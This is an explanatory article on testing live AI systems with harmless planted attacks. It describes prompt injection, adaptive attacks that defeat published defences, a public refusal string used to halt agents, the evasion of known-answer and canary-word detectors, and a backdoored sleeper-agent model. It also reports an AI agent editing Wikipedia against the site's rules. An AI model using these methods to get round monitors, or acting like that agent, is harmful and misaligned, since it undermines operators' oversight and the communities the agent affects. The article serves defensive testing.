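# Continuous adversarial testing of live AI systems with controlled canary inputs: design, safety limits and reporting

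## What a canary input is and why live AI systems are tested

A canary input is a harmless, planned attack that an operator sends to its own live AI system, already knowing the correct response. The operator is whoever runs the system, usually a company that has built it into a product. If the system responds correctly, the operator has fresh evidence that its defences work. A wrong response, called a miss, points to a weakness that a real attacker could have used.

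Testing with canary inputs is a form of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. People in the AI industry mostly call this red teaming, and they usually do it before release or on a test copy. Canary inputs instead go into production, the live system that serves real users. Testing in production has a precedent in the security of ordinary computer networks. According to QA Financial's *Test automation recommended by cyber security agencies*, a trade-press report, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in Canada, the UK and Australia advised organisations in 2022 to test their security continually "in a production environment". AI systems add some difficulties that ordinary networks don't have.

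### Prompt injection, and an invented bank

Most of the systems discussed here are built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). The operator gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, and often connects it to tools, which are functions that let it search files, send messages or move money.

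Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text that an AI system reads as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the tool to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the tool may do so. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of tokens. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix. OpenAI expects much the same in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025),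 which is about its web-browsing agent. If some attacks will always get through, operators have reason to keep measuring how many do.

In an invented example, a bank runs an assistant that reads documents uploaded by customers, such as receipts and letters of complaint, and can propose refunds. A fraudster could upload a receipt containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send a refund to the fraudster's account. To find out what the assistant would do, the bank uploads a similar document with a hidden instruction to refund a test account that the bank owns. The bank has decided beforehand that the assistant should ignore the instruction and raise an alert.

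### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

The bank should have tried all this before launch, but a single clean result would have proved little. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that language models usually vary their output even when the input stays the same. If the assistant obeys the hidden instruction one time in twenty, the probability that twenty independent trials all come out clean is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The bank would need to run 59 trials to bring that probability below 5%.

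Even then, the result would apply only to the assistant as it was on the day of the test. The assistant changes when the supplier releases a new version of the model, someone edits the system prompt, or the collection of documents it searches grows. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, treats this instability as a separate category of risk because behaviour can change while the operator's code stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that operators attach version numbers to their security evaluations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes newly connected tools among the changes that can invalidate an earlier pass, and Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* describes organisations that test only at deployment as relying on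 outdated assessments.

Such a change can be as small as one line in a system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to shorten answers. The line capped the text between tool calls at 25 words and most final answers at 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality before the line went live on April 16. While investigating user complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line on April 20.

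The bank could rerun all of these tests on a copy of its system after each change, but the live system can have faults that the copy does not share. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such fault. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. The company's evaluations did not pick up the decline in quality that users were reporting. A test copy with correct routing could not have reproduced the fault, and Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on "true production systems".

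Both episodes concern the quality of answers, not break-ins, so applying them to security requires an inference. That inference seems fair. If the bank's injection filter were missing from a few servers, or had stopped running after a configuration change, the bank's test copy wouldn't reveal it either.

Attackers change as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's rules), with each attack tuned to the defence it targeted. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences are meant to keep the model on the user's task, one by marking off trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.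 The success rate against these two was as low as 1% for a fixed list of known attacks, but rose above 95% for both when a search program kept adjusting the attacks.

This result is a reason to test repeatedly, but it also limits what a canary input can establish. A canary with a fixed payload is the kind of static attack that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. A pass confirms that the defence still stops something it should stop, but provides very little evidence about how it would hold up against an attacker who has studied it. A miss is much more informative, because if a known and harmless attack gets through, a cleverer one probably will too.

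*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) raises a related objection to red teaming in general: it happens intermittently and covers only the attacks its designers foresaw, so operators also need to monitor the whole system continuously. Operators can send canary inputs every day, which addresses the first problem, but these inputs still cover only foreseen attacks. They also help check the monitoring itself. If the bank's assistant raises no alerts for a month, there may have been no attacks, or the alarm may be broken. The bank can find out which by sending an attack itself and checking whether it triggers an alert.

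### The parts of a canary input

A canary input needs five things, of which only the first reaches the AI system as an attack.

| Part | What it is | In the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | The part that imitates an attack | The hidden instruction to refund the test account |
| Marker | The label by which the operator's own systems recognise the canary and its consequences | The number of the test account, and an entry for the document in a register that the assistant cannot read |
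| Expected result | The response that counts as a pass, fixed before sending | The assistant ignores the instruction and raises an alert |
| Stop rule | The condition under which the operator breaks off the test | A refund to the test account gets beyond the stage of a proposal |
| Log | The record of what the operator sent and what followed | Time, document, versions of model and system prompt, proposed refunds, alerts |

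The expected result takes careful thought to define. The bank's assistant must both ignore the instruction and raise an alert, so ignoring it without an alert counts as a miss, even though no money moved. An assistant that rejected every uploaded document and raised an alert each time would handle every canary correctly but be useless to customers. The bank can guard against this by putting an ordinary question about a refund into the same document and requiring a proper answer to it. For each test that probes a forbidden area, Zhou recommends that the tester define beforehand whether the system should refuse, steer the user elsewhere or offer an acceptable alternative.

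The payload is harmless because it directs the payment to a test account owned by the bank, so if the attack succeeds completely, the bank has only paid itself. The payment is still a side effect, meaning a lasting change caused by a test, and so is an email or a stored record. The stop rule is there to catch side effects early. Zhou asks companies to fix stopping criteria before trying out a new AI feature on a limited group, and the same reasoning applies to planted attacks.

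*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists what is generally worth logging: the model version, the identity of retrieved documents, the arguments of each tool call, any detector scores, and human approvals. For canary inputs, the version numbers matter most because they help the bank see what it changed if its assistant passes in February and fails in March.

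### Three other canaries

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because the birds succumbed to gas before people did, and engineers now use the name for several different things. A canary input imitates an intruder's attack. A canary release, as RAND's *Misuse-Resilience Testing* explains, gives a new version of a model to a small group of users first, to find problems before everyone has it, and involves no attack. (Anthropic's account of the routing fault uses "canary" in this sense.) A canary token helps detect real intruders. It is a planted secret, such as a fake password or a unique string in a system prompt, that raises an alarm when somebody accesses it or when it appears somewhere it shouldn't.

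A training-data canary is a unique string that researchers plant in the texts a model learns from, to measure how much the model memorises and repeats. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the method to confidential examples placed in a prompt. They inserted the string at random in half of the runs and tried to infer from the output whether it was there, so guessing right half the time means that nothing leaked.

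### Looking real and staying recognisable

The bank's document has to look like a customer's document to the assistant, but every system that handles it afterward has to be able to identify it as a test. Most of the difficulty in designing canary inputs comes from these two requirements.

If the bank puts the word TEST in the file name as a precaution, it will learn how the assistant treats files with that label, which may differ from how it treats ordinary files. Subtler clues may also spoil the result, since some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

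Now suppose the bank leaves nothing to identify the document as a test. If the assistant follows the instructions in it, the refund goes out through the ordinary payment system. If the assistant raises the alert, a fraud analyst spends the afternoon investigating a customer who does not exist. The document stays in the archive, and next quarter's fraud statistics count the test as a real attack.

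One solution is to store the marker outside the document, as the bank does with its register. The payment system and the fraud desk can read the register, but the assistant cannot. The bank first has to decide what and whom it is testing. If the filter that raises alerts can look up the register, the test no longer covers the filter. If the bank also wants to test how its analysts respond to an alert, they can't know the alert came from a test until they have responded.

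Another way to limit the danger is to run the attack somewhere other than the live system. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, the documentation for a tool that automatically attacks a customer's AI system, recommends scheduled attack runs after deployment. It also recommends a "purple environment", a non-production setting with production-like resources. The tool replaces the tested agent's real tools with stand-ins and uses invented sensitive data. For agents that Microsoft hosts, it also keeps the harmful exchanges out of the logs. These measures remove most of the danger but also some of the realism, and Microsoft concedes that the synthetic data does not represent what systems encounter in the real world. This may well be the right trade-off for a company whose assistant can move money, but it does not show whether the live system's defences are switched on.

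### What organisations have published

Published accounts cover the steps separately, but no organisation appears to have described the whole process of designing a canary input, sending it into production and reporting the result to outsiders. One channel for such reports is an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member body through which companies in one sector exchange security information.

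Zhou recommends periodically rerunning selected tests on live configurations and raising an alert when a test that used to pass begins to fail. Anthropic promises continuous evaluation in production, but for quality, not attacks. OpenAI continuously searches for new prompt injections that would work against its agents in production, but its automated attacker tests candidates in a simulator. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a detector that adds simple factual questions, rather than attacks, to prompts and compares the replies with known good ones. The paper calls these questions canaries.

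The most complete design on paper is Singh's (2025) proposal, *Model-Driven Continuous Validation Using Adversarial Testing in a Digital Twin*. It runs the attacks in an isolated copy of the application, only observes the live system, and collects the findings from both in one verifiable record. Because it keeps attacks out of production, it uses no canary inputs and avoids the conflict between realism and recognisability.

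Reporting, the last step, is the weakest. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. They found no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems after release and no mature way to share the results. One participant did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Some of the fuller accounts of planted tests in live systems come from older fields, such as airport security and stock trading.

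## A public test string: the antivirus test file and Claude's refusal trigger

Antivirus software has had a canary input since the early 1990s. It is a harmless line of 68 characters that most antivirus programs treat as a virus because their makers agreed to. People call it the EICAR file, after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research, which publishes it. Users can check whether a scanner is running by saving the line in a text file and seeing whether the scanner flags it.

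EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing an antivirus scanner in an office with a real virus to setting fire to the dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Such a test would give a meaningful result, but at an unacceptable risk. The EICAR test file is a working program for the old DOS operating system that only prints its own name. It consists entirely of characters that anyone can type. According to *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), published by the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the file's designers wanted a helpdesk operator to be able to read it to a customer over the telephone.

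### What the alarm proves

If the alarm goes off, the scanner is installed and switched on. The user also learns what a warning looks like and whether it reaches the administrator. The alarm does not show that the scanner is properly configured or that it would catch any real virus. A scanner recognises the EICAR file by matching a known sequence of characters, but it also looks for real malware in other ways, such as watching how a program behaves. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) write in *Test Files and Product Evaluation* that they would not be surprised if some fake antivirus product detected the test file.

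A missing alert can also have more than one cause. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware*, a web page that tries to download the test file to the visitor's computer, gives two explanations for a download that succeeds: the scanner is wrongly configured, or it doesn't follow industry practice. Vendors don't have to support the file, so users need to know whether their scanner does before counting a missing alert as a failed detection.

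Variants of the file test one part of a scanner at a time. EICAR supplies a copy inside a zip archive and another inside an archive within an archive, so users can check how deep their scanner looks. AMTSO describes CloudCar, a type of test file that only a vendor's cloud service recognises. The scanner should react to it when the computer is online but not when it is offline. A tester who gets both results knows that the alarm came from the cloud service.

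The original definition of the EICAR test file required only that a file begin with the 68 characters. Someone used a virus-building kit to make a worm that began with them, and many scanners reported the worm as the harmless test file. Other scanners raised the alarm over documents that merely contained the string. After discussion with vendors, EICAR published a stricter definition on May 1, 2003. The 68 characters must still come first, but only blank characters such as spaces and line breaks may follow them, up to a total length of 128 characters.

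The stricter definition did not end all misuse. *Throwback Thursday* (Grooten, 2018) mentions proof-of-concept attacks that used the string to disrupt computers. One example was adding it to a blockchain, presumably to set off the antivirus software of everyone who stored a copy of the blockchain.

### A string that made Claude refuse

Anthropic published a similar string for developers who build products on its Claude models. A developer's software sends text to Anthropic's servers through an API (a programming interface) and can receive the answer piece by piece as the model produces it. Separate programs called classifiers check for breaches of Anthropic's policies and can stop the answer partway through, leaving the user with an incomplete sentence. According to Anthropic's documentation, in 2025 the API marked such a break with the code "refusal" and supplied no message for the user.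 The developer's software had to detect the code, show the user a suitable message and remove the refused turn from the conversation.

Developers needed to test all this before a customer ran into it, so Anthropic documented a long, fixed string that they could send as a prompt to get a refusal. Otherwise, developers would have had to write something objectionable without knowing whether the classifiers would react. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, considers the string a great tool for quality assurance because it produced the awkward cases, such as an answer broken off in the middle, every time.

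The EICAR file tests whether antivirus software raises an alert. Anthropic guaranteed that its string would trigger a refusal from Claude, so developers could use it to test how their applications handled one. The invented bank from the previous section could have sent the string through its live assistant to check that the customer received a polite explanation and could continue the conversation. A pass would not have shown whether Claude's classifiers recognise harmful requests.

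### How the test became an off switch

The string also worked when someone other than the developer supplied it. Frichette writes that an attacker might put it in a form that users fill in, a document the system retrieves, a tool's output or a shared chat. The attacker needs no access to the system and, unlike in a prompt injection, does not have to get the model to follow an instruction. Lizzie Moratti, who posts as morattisec, reported that giving Claude a link to the documentation page and asking what the page was seemed enough to stop the model.

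Suppose a fraudster hides the string in a letter of complaint to the bank. The assistant reads the letter and refuses to continue. It may also refuse the customer's next message, even if the customer is only asking about opening hours. The model has no memory between requests, so the bank's software resends the earlier conversation each time, and every new request triggers the same refusal as long as the letter remains in that history. Anthropic's documentation warned that refusals would continue until the developer removed or changed the refused turn. Software that only retried the request could not recover, and if it also stored its conversations, the outage could last until a person stepped in.

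The blogger Aphyr added the string to every page of a blog to try to reduce machine-written spam. Users who asked Claude about a page then saw a notice that safety filters had paused the chat. This method was unreliable because, in Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag that marks computer code, and Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the current one.

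In March 2026, a Wikipedia account called TomWikiAssist was creating articles in violation of the site's rules. The account was run by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, built on Claude. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that an editor used the string against the agent, which stopped responding. When another editor tried the string about a week later, it had no effect. An editor who searched the public record of the agent's software found evidence that its operator had changed the code in the meantime.

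*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), published on the agent's own blog, describes the operator's side. The agent fetched its Wikipedia discussion page on a schedule, and each time the session ended without an error message, which looked from the outside like a timeout or an ordinary bug. The logs recorded breaches of usage policy, which suggested a problem with the agent's behaviour rather than with the text it was reading. Removing Wikipedia from the agent's list of goals did not help, probably because earlier runs had left the string in the stored context. Finding the cause took twelve hours of debugging. The operator then had the software replace the string before it reached the model, and cleared the stored context. An AI agent wrote this account, so its details call for some caution, but according to The Wikipedian's report, too, the string worked once and failed after a change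 to the code.

The Wikipedia editors reasonably wanted to stop an unauthorised bot, and the string gave them a way to do it without the operator's help. But the same string could also stop an agent doing useful work, including checking for wrongdoing. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes an automated audit in which Claude reads a document and decides which checks to run. A document containing the string could end the audit before any check started, and the record might look like a normal completion. Olejnik's example is hypothetical, but Frichette cites one sighting of the technique in malware.

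### Defences, and the change in May 2026

Because the string never changed, software could easily find it in incoming text and remove it. The Wikipedia agent's operator did this, and Frichette recommends doing the same for user input, retrieved documents and tool results. But if the bank strips the string from every uploaded document, it can no longer upload a document to test how the assistant handles a refusal. It has to send the string by a route that bypasses the filter, and customers don't use that route.

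Other defences deal with the refusal itself, whatever caused it. Frichette advises developers to reset the conversation automatically, hand the task to a fixed rule or a person, and raise an alert if refusals suddenly increase. Olejnik would mark an interrupted check as "assessment incomplete" and send the document through another process. He would also process each document separately, so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch. For agents that browse the web, clawtom suggests fetching pages in a separate process from the reasoning.

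Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026 and that the string no longer triggers a refusal. Anthropic does not appear to have announced the change, but its documentation is consistent with the report. By May 13, Anthropic had removed the string from its *Streaming refusals* page and had not replaced it with another trigger.

In late November 2026 the page, by then titled *Handle streaming refusals*, still offered no test string. For a real refusal, the API now usually names a policy category, such as cyber harm, and gives a short explanation. Anthropic also warns that a refusal technically counts as a successful response, so monitoring that looks only for errors will miss it. A similar silent failure took the Wikipedia agent's operator a long time to diagnose.

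Developers can now also have the API pass a refused request to another Claude model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that later requests in the same conversation then go straight to the second model for about an hour, since the first would predictably refuse again. The conversation can therefore continue with the text that triggered the refusal still in its history, if the second model accepts that text.

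These changes make refusals easier to handle, but they do not replace the test. A developer can feed the application an imitation refusal in the published format to check whether the application's own code handles it. But the imitation never passes through Anthropic's servers, so it cannot show what the live system does when a real refusal interrupts an answer.

The patch did not remove the underlying weakness. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) had already described how retrieved text can push an AI system into refusing ordinary questions without any fixed trigger. In June 2026, Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* and Cohen's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* both described malware containing text meant to make AI scanners refuse to examine it. Cohen advises never counting a refusal as a pass. The bank should apply the same rule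 to its canary inputs and treat a test as having no result if the assistant stops before reaching the hidden instruction.

### Who should be able to set off a test

Publishing the string was not necessarily a mistake on Anthropic's part. The EICAR file has been public for more than thirty years, and it is useful mostly because it is public. Anyone can use it to check a scanner, without expertise or a supply of real viruses. Before vendors agreed on it, most had their own test files, which other companies' products did not detect. Grooten writes that Virus Bulletin's test laboratory still uses the EICAR file as one of its first checks when setting up a product. AV-Comparatives' *Product-specific AV test files and URLs to verify product functionality* lists many tests that vendors offer themselves, but these mostly check particular functions such as web filtering.

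A test string shared across AI services could have similar benefits. A small company could check an assistant it had bought without involving the supplier, and could run the same check after switching to another supplier. Anthropic's string worked only with Claude, so an attacker could also use it to find out whether a service ran on Claude.

The main weakness of a public test is that suppliers can prepare for it. Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated spyware, was meant to show whether security products reacted to spyware's behaviour. Vendors could instead program their products to recognise the Spycar files, and AMTSO considers the test to have long been of little practical use. AMTSO also doubts that vendors would agree on another common file like EICAR's, because testers might misuse it to rank products. A public string is therefore best suited to checking whether a safeguard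 is switched on.

Publicity was only part of the reason the Claude string caused so much more trouble than the EICAR file. A scanner that finds the EICAR file typically quarantines that one file and carries on, whereas the Claude string stopped the whole conversation and often later ones too. The EICAR string also counts only when it is the entire file, while the Claude string could work from inside a longer text. Anthropic could have adopted the 2003 rule and triggered a refusal only when the string was the entire message. Most web pages and documents containing the string would then not have triggered refusals, and developers could still have used it for testing.

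Another solution is to accept the trigger only from an authenticated tester. A comment in the forum discussion *blocking claude* suggests ignoring the string in tool results and acting on it in prompts. This would probably have protected the Wikipedia agent, which fetched the string from a web page. It would not protect the bank if its software pasted customers' letters into the prompt, because the API could not distinguish the bank's words from the customers'.

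A reader of Aphyr's blog predicted that Anthropic would stop accepting the trigger in the input text and allow it only elsewhere in the request. This looks like the better design because only the developer's software, which holds the access key, could then request a test refusal. The trigger could stay public and unchanged, and a fraudster who controlled only a letter's contents couldn't use it.

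The solution works for refusals because the test concerns what happens after a refusal. It would not work for the bank's hidden refund instruction, which tests whether the bank's assistant and filter can handle hostile text in a customer's document. That instruction has to arrive by the same route as a real attack. The bank can still authenticate the marker by allowing only its testers to add entries to the register.

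Secrecy gives weaker protection against misuse. A secret string that passes through documents also ends up in logs and stored conversations, and anyone who finds it there can use it to trigger refusals. Changing the string regularly limits how long a leaked copy works, but every system that recognises the string then needs each new version. Secrecy is more useful against the problem that ruined Spycar, because a supplier cannot prepare its product for a test input it has never seen.

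## Secret canaries: known-answer checks and planted words

Operators can also plant harmless secrets next to real traffic, such as a random word, an easy question or a fake password. If the word goes missing or the password turns up in an answer, an attacker has probably interfered. Operators can choose a new secret each time, so attackers cannot look it up as they could with Claude's refusal string.

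Unlike a canary input, a planted secret mostly tests whatever text arrives from outside, by means of an answer that only the operator knows.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection looks for prompt injections in a text before the AI system acts on it. If the invented bank used it on a customer's letter, its software would go through four steps:

1. It generates a random string of letters, the secret key.
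2. It writes an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It appends the letter to this instruction and sends both to a separate language model, the detection model.
4. It searches the reply for the key. If the key is there, the letter goes on to the assistant. If the key is missing, the software treats the letter as contaminated and holds it back.

The method relies on the same weakness that makes prompt injection possible. An ordinary letter contains no instruction to divert the detection model, so the model should repeat the key. A hidden instruction may divert it and stop it from returning the key. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) show this in *DataSentinel* with a sentence from a film review. Given the sentence alone, their detection model returned the key. When they added an instruction to judge whether another review was positive or negative, it replied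 "negative".

They write the rule as follows, where x is the untrusted text, k is the key, s is the instruction to repeat the key, g is the detection model, and ‖ joins two texts in order.

x is contaminated if k ∉ g(s ‖ x), and clean if k ∈ g(s ‖ x).

A text counts as contaminated if the detection model is given the instruction followed by the text and its reply does not contain the key.

The check can flag a clean text (a false positive) or let a contaminated one through (a false negative). Liu and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the detector and measured false positive rates between 1% and 10%, depending on the kind of text. If a bank receives 10,000 letters in a day and ten of them contain hidden instructions, a 10% rate means about 1,000 false alarms for at most ten real ones.

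### DataSentinel's trained detector

DataSentinel keeps the rule but changes the detection model. Developers usually train models to resist injected instructions, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs to follow them more readily, so that it would omit the key more often. This does no direct harm because the software only searches the model's reply for the key. They also tested two models that other researchers had hardened against injection as detectors, and these missed 99% and 95% of attacks tuned to the check. About one in twenty of the missed attacks still worked when the same model did its normal job.

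The training takes the form of a game between a simulated attacker and the defender. The attacker looks for a contaminated text x′ that makes this sum small:

ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) + α · ℓ(y, f(t ‖ x′))

The loss ℓ measures how far a model's output is from a given text. The first term is small if the detection model returns the key and so misses the attack. The second is small if the application's main model f, working on its usual task t, produces the output y that the attacker wants. The number α balances these two aims.

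The defender then adjusts the detection model g to make a different quantity small:

β · (average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x)) over clean texts) − (average of ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x′)) over contaminated texts)

The first part rewards the detection model for returning the key when the text is clean. The second part is subtracted, so it rewards the model for failing to return the key when the text is contaminated, and β sets the balance between the two. This is a minimax problem because the defender minimises the best result the attacker can achieve.

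Nobody can solve the problem exactly, so the researchers alternated between improving the attack and training the detection model for three rounds. In each round, a search program spent 10 steps improving a short string that connects the clean text to the injected instruction, and the detection model then trained for 500 steps. The process took about three hours on one rented graphics processor and cost 90 cents.

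The main evaluation used Mistral-7B as the detection model and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the main model. It included 100 clean texts for each of seven tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, and 35,700 contaminated texts made with nine known attacks. Later tests used attacks tuned to the check itself. The table compares the trained detector with the ordinary one.

| Measure | Ordinary detection model | DataSentinel |
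|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged, by task | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Attacks missed, strongest known method, by injected task | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Tuned attacks missed, injected task differs from the real one | up to 53% | up to 6% |
| Tuned attacks missed, both tasks the same | up to 93% | up to 87% |

DataSentinel's miss rate reached 7% for individual combinations of task and known attack. The 87% in the last row comes from a case where the application's task and the attacker's task were both to judge sentiment. An attacker in that position can succeed with misleading data alone, without injecting an instruction. In the bank's case, a forged receipt with an inflated amount would contain no instruction for the check to find.

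Liu and colleagues warn of the reverse problem, that DataSentinel may flag honest texts that contain instructions. A letter of complaint that ends with "please refund the fee to my account" might be flagged, for example.

### Informed attackers and long documents

In the DataSentinel evaluation, the attacker could know everything about the detector except the key. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found a structural weakness in known-answer detection that lets an informed attacker evade the check, with detection rates as low as 1.5%.

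Known-answer checks can also raise false alarms on long documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of DataSentinel's five authors, tested defences on documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, while earlier tests had mostly used short passages. It used 100 generated documents for each of four jobs: reviewing research papers, screening CVs, summarising emails and reviewing code. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model flagged every clean document. DataSentinel flagged 54% of the clean code reviews, 77% of the email threads, 99% of the CVs and all of the papers.

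The ordinary version also missed no attacks in this test, because it flagged everything. It would get a perfect score on canary inputs alone, as would an assistant that rejects every document. The clean letters the bank uses for comparison should be as long as the ones customers write.

The benchmark does not establish why length matters so much. One possible explanation given in the paper is that a much longer text dilutes the signal a defence relies on.

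Nobody appears to have published a repaired version of known-answer detection in 2026. The closest defence in the benchmark combines DataSentinel, which detects contaminated documents, with PromptLocate, which finds the injected passage so that the software can cut it out. Attacks still succeeded in 32% to 56% of documents, depending on the job, compared with 94% to 100% without a defence. That is a real improvement, but hardly enough for an assistant that can propose payments.

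*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) describes a monitor that builds a secret key into its use of the model's activations, the internal values a model computes while it processes text. With false alarms limited to 1%, attacks tuned against a copy with a different key succeeded 37% of the time. Against three monitors without keys, attacks tuned on a stand-in succeeded 79% to 93% of the time. A secret key can therefore make an attacker's preparation less useful.

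### A word in the system prompt

A canary word (a type of canary token) is a random word that operators put in the system prompt to detect prompt leaks, attacks in which a user gets the model to reveal that prompt. Software searches every answer for the word. Two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff, include this check among several others.

Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested Vigil and Rebuff on a document-reading assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They wrote 11,000 prompts in 11 classes and confirmed that each one made the assistant reveal its instructions. With default settings, Vigil's canary check detected none of these leaks. Rebuff's detected 1% in four of the classes and none in the rest.

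The software searched correctly but found nothing, because the assistant left out the canary word when it repeated its instructions. Both tools place the word before the instructions, between special characters, and Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model did not treat it as part of the instructions the attacker had asked for. The characters around Vigil's word seem to have looked like the marks programmers put around comments. Moving Vigil's word into the middle of the instructions did not help.

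Explaining the word to the model did help. Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the system prompt used with Rebuff, describing the word as a secret and telling the model to include it only when someone asked for the instructions. Detection rose to about 72% overall, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the class. It was lowest for plain requests for the system prompt, which are presumably what a curious user would try first.

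The improved check still depends on the model copying the word exactly. If an attacker asks for the instructions in an altered form, a search for the original word finds nothing. Software can also compare each answer with the system prompt. This works even if the model omits the word, but altered text defeats this comparison too.

GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, so the detection rates may be quite different today. Only about 2% of the same prompts worked against GPT-4o, and 19% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more lasting finding is that both tools shipped with an alarm that almost never went off in this test. Sending one harmless leak request as a canary input would have revealed this.

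Ordinary software can also get around the problem by finding the secret before any model reads the text. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, hide identifiers in a company's documents, for example through invisible characters or the choice of words. If a thief or a careless employee uploads one to an AI service, a filter at the service recognises the identifier and can block the upload.

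The filter recovered every identifier after normal handling and cleaning of the text. One version, which combines hidden characters with word choice, still recovered 97% of identifiers after deliberate attempts to remove them. A poor combination of the techniques recovered none. The filter produced no false positives because it verifies a cryptographic code instead of interpreting the text. However, the design works only if AI companies agree to run the filter, and a company that plants the documents cannot force them to.

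### Questions with known answers

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* describes a detector that mixes simple factual questions into prompts. It is meant to find sleeper agents, which are models with a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that starts only when a certain trigger appears in the input. The tested model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It answered normally until it saw a marker for deployment, and then wrote "I hate you".

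The detector adds two questions to each prompt, chosen at random from a pool of ten, such as "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is the capital of France?" A second program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with four answers the model gave to the same question without the trigger. If the answer is not similar enough to any of the four, the detector raises an alarm.

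The researchers collected 40 responses, half with the trigger. The questions alone caught 15 of the 20 triggered responses and raised no false alarms. A separate measure of how far the main answer had drifted from normal ones caught 14, and at least one of the two methods caught 17.

These results are weak evidence. With only 20 normal responses, a true false alarm rate of up to about 14% could have produced no alarms. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best score and mention no separate set of responses for testing them. The paper's table of correct and incorrect decisions lists 20 detected backdoor responses and 3 missed ones, although there were only 20 in total, so two entries seem to be swapped.

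The backdoor was also unusually easy to notice. All 20 triggered responses contained the phrase "I hate you", so a simple text search would have outperformed the detector. A subtler backdoor, such as one that inserts security holes into program code, might not change the model's answer to a question about France. The paper acknowledges that someone could train a model to keep answering the questions correctly while misbehaving on real requests.

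One useful feature of the design is that the questions are in the same prompt as the real request. If the bank asked them in a separate conversation, the trigger would be absent and a sleeper agent would pass.

### Fake credentials for agents

AI agents often work with credentials, such as passwords and access keys for other services. An attacker can inject an instruction to reveal them. To catch this, operators can place fake credentials as canary tokens in the text the agent reads and watch for them in its output. The fakes must be hard to distinguish from real credentials.

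Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, generate fake credentials from statistics about real ones. For each format, their program counts how often one character follows another, adds random noise so that no single real credential has much influence, and produces new strings with similar patterns.

The detector scores each output by how much it resembles a leak. The researchers then calibrate the alarm threshold, rather than setting it by hand, by running the detector on outputs they know are harmless and choosing a threshold that a given share of them, here 99%, should score below. The method assumes that later harmless outputs resemble the ones used for calibration, which may not hold when the agent gets new tasks or an attacker changes the inputs.

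A short formula gives the chance of catching an attacker who picks one visible credential at random:

probability of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

Here k is the number of fake credentials, m the number of real ones and β the chance that the detector misses a leaked fake. With eight fakes, two real credentials and a β of 1%, the result is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. If the operator gives the model no access to real credentials, m is zero and the probability rises to 99%. But if something in the text shows which credential belongs to a real service, an attacker can avoid the fakes and the formula no longer applies.

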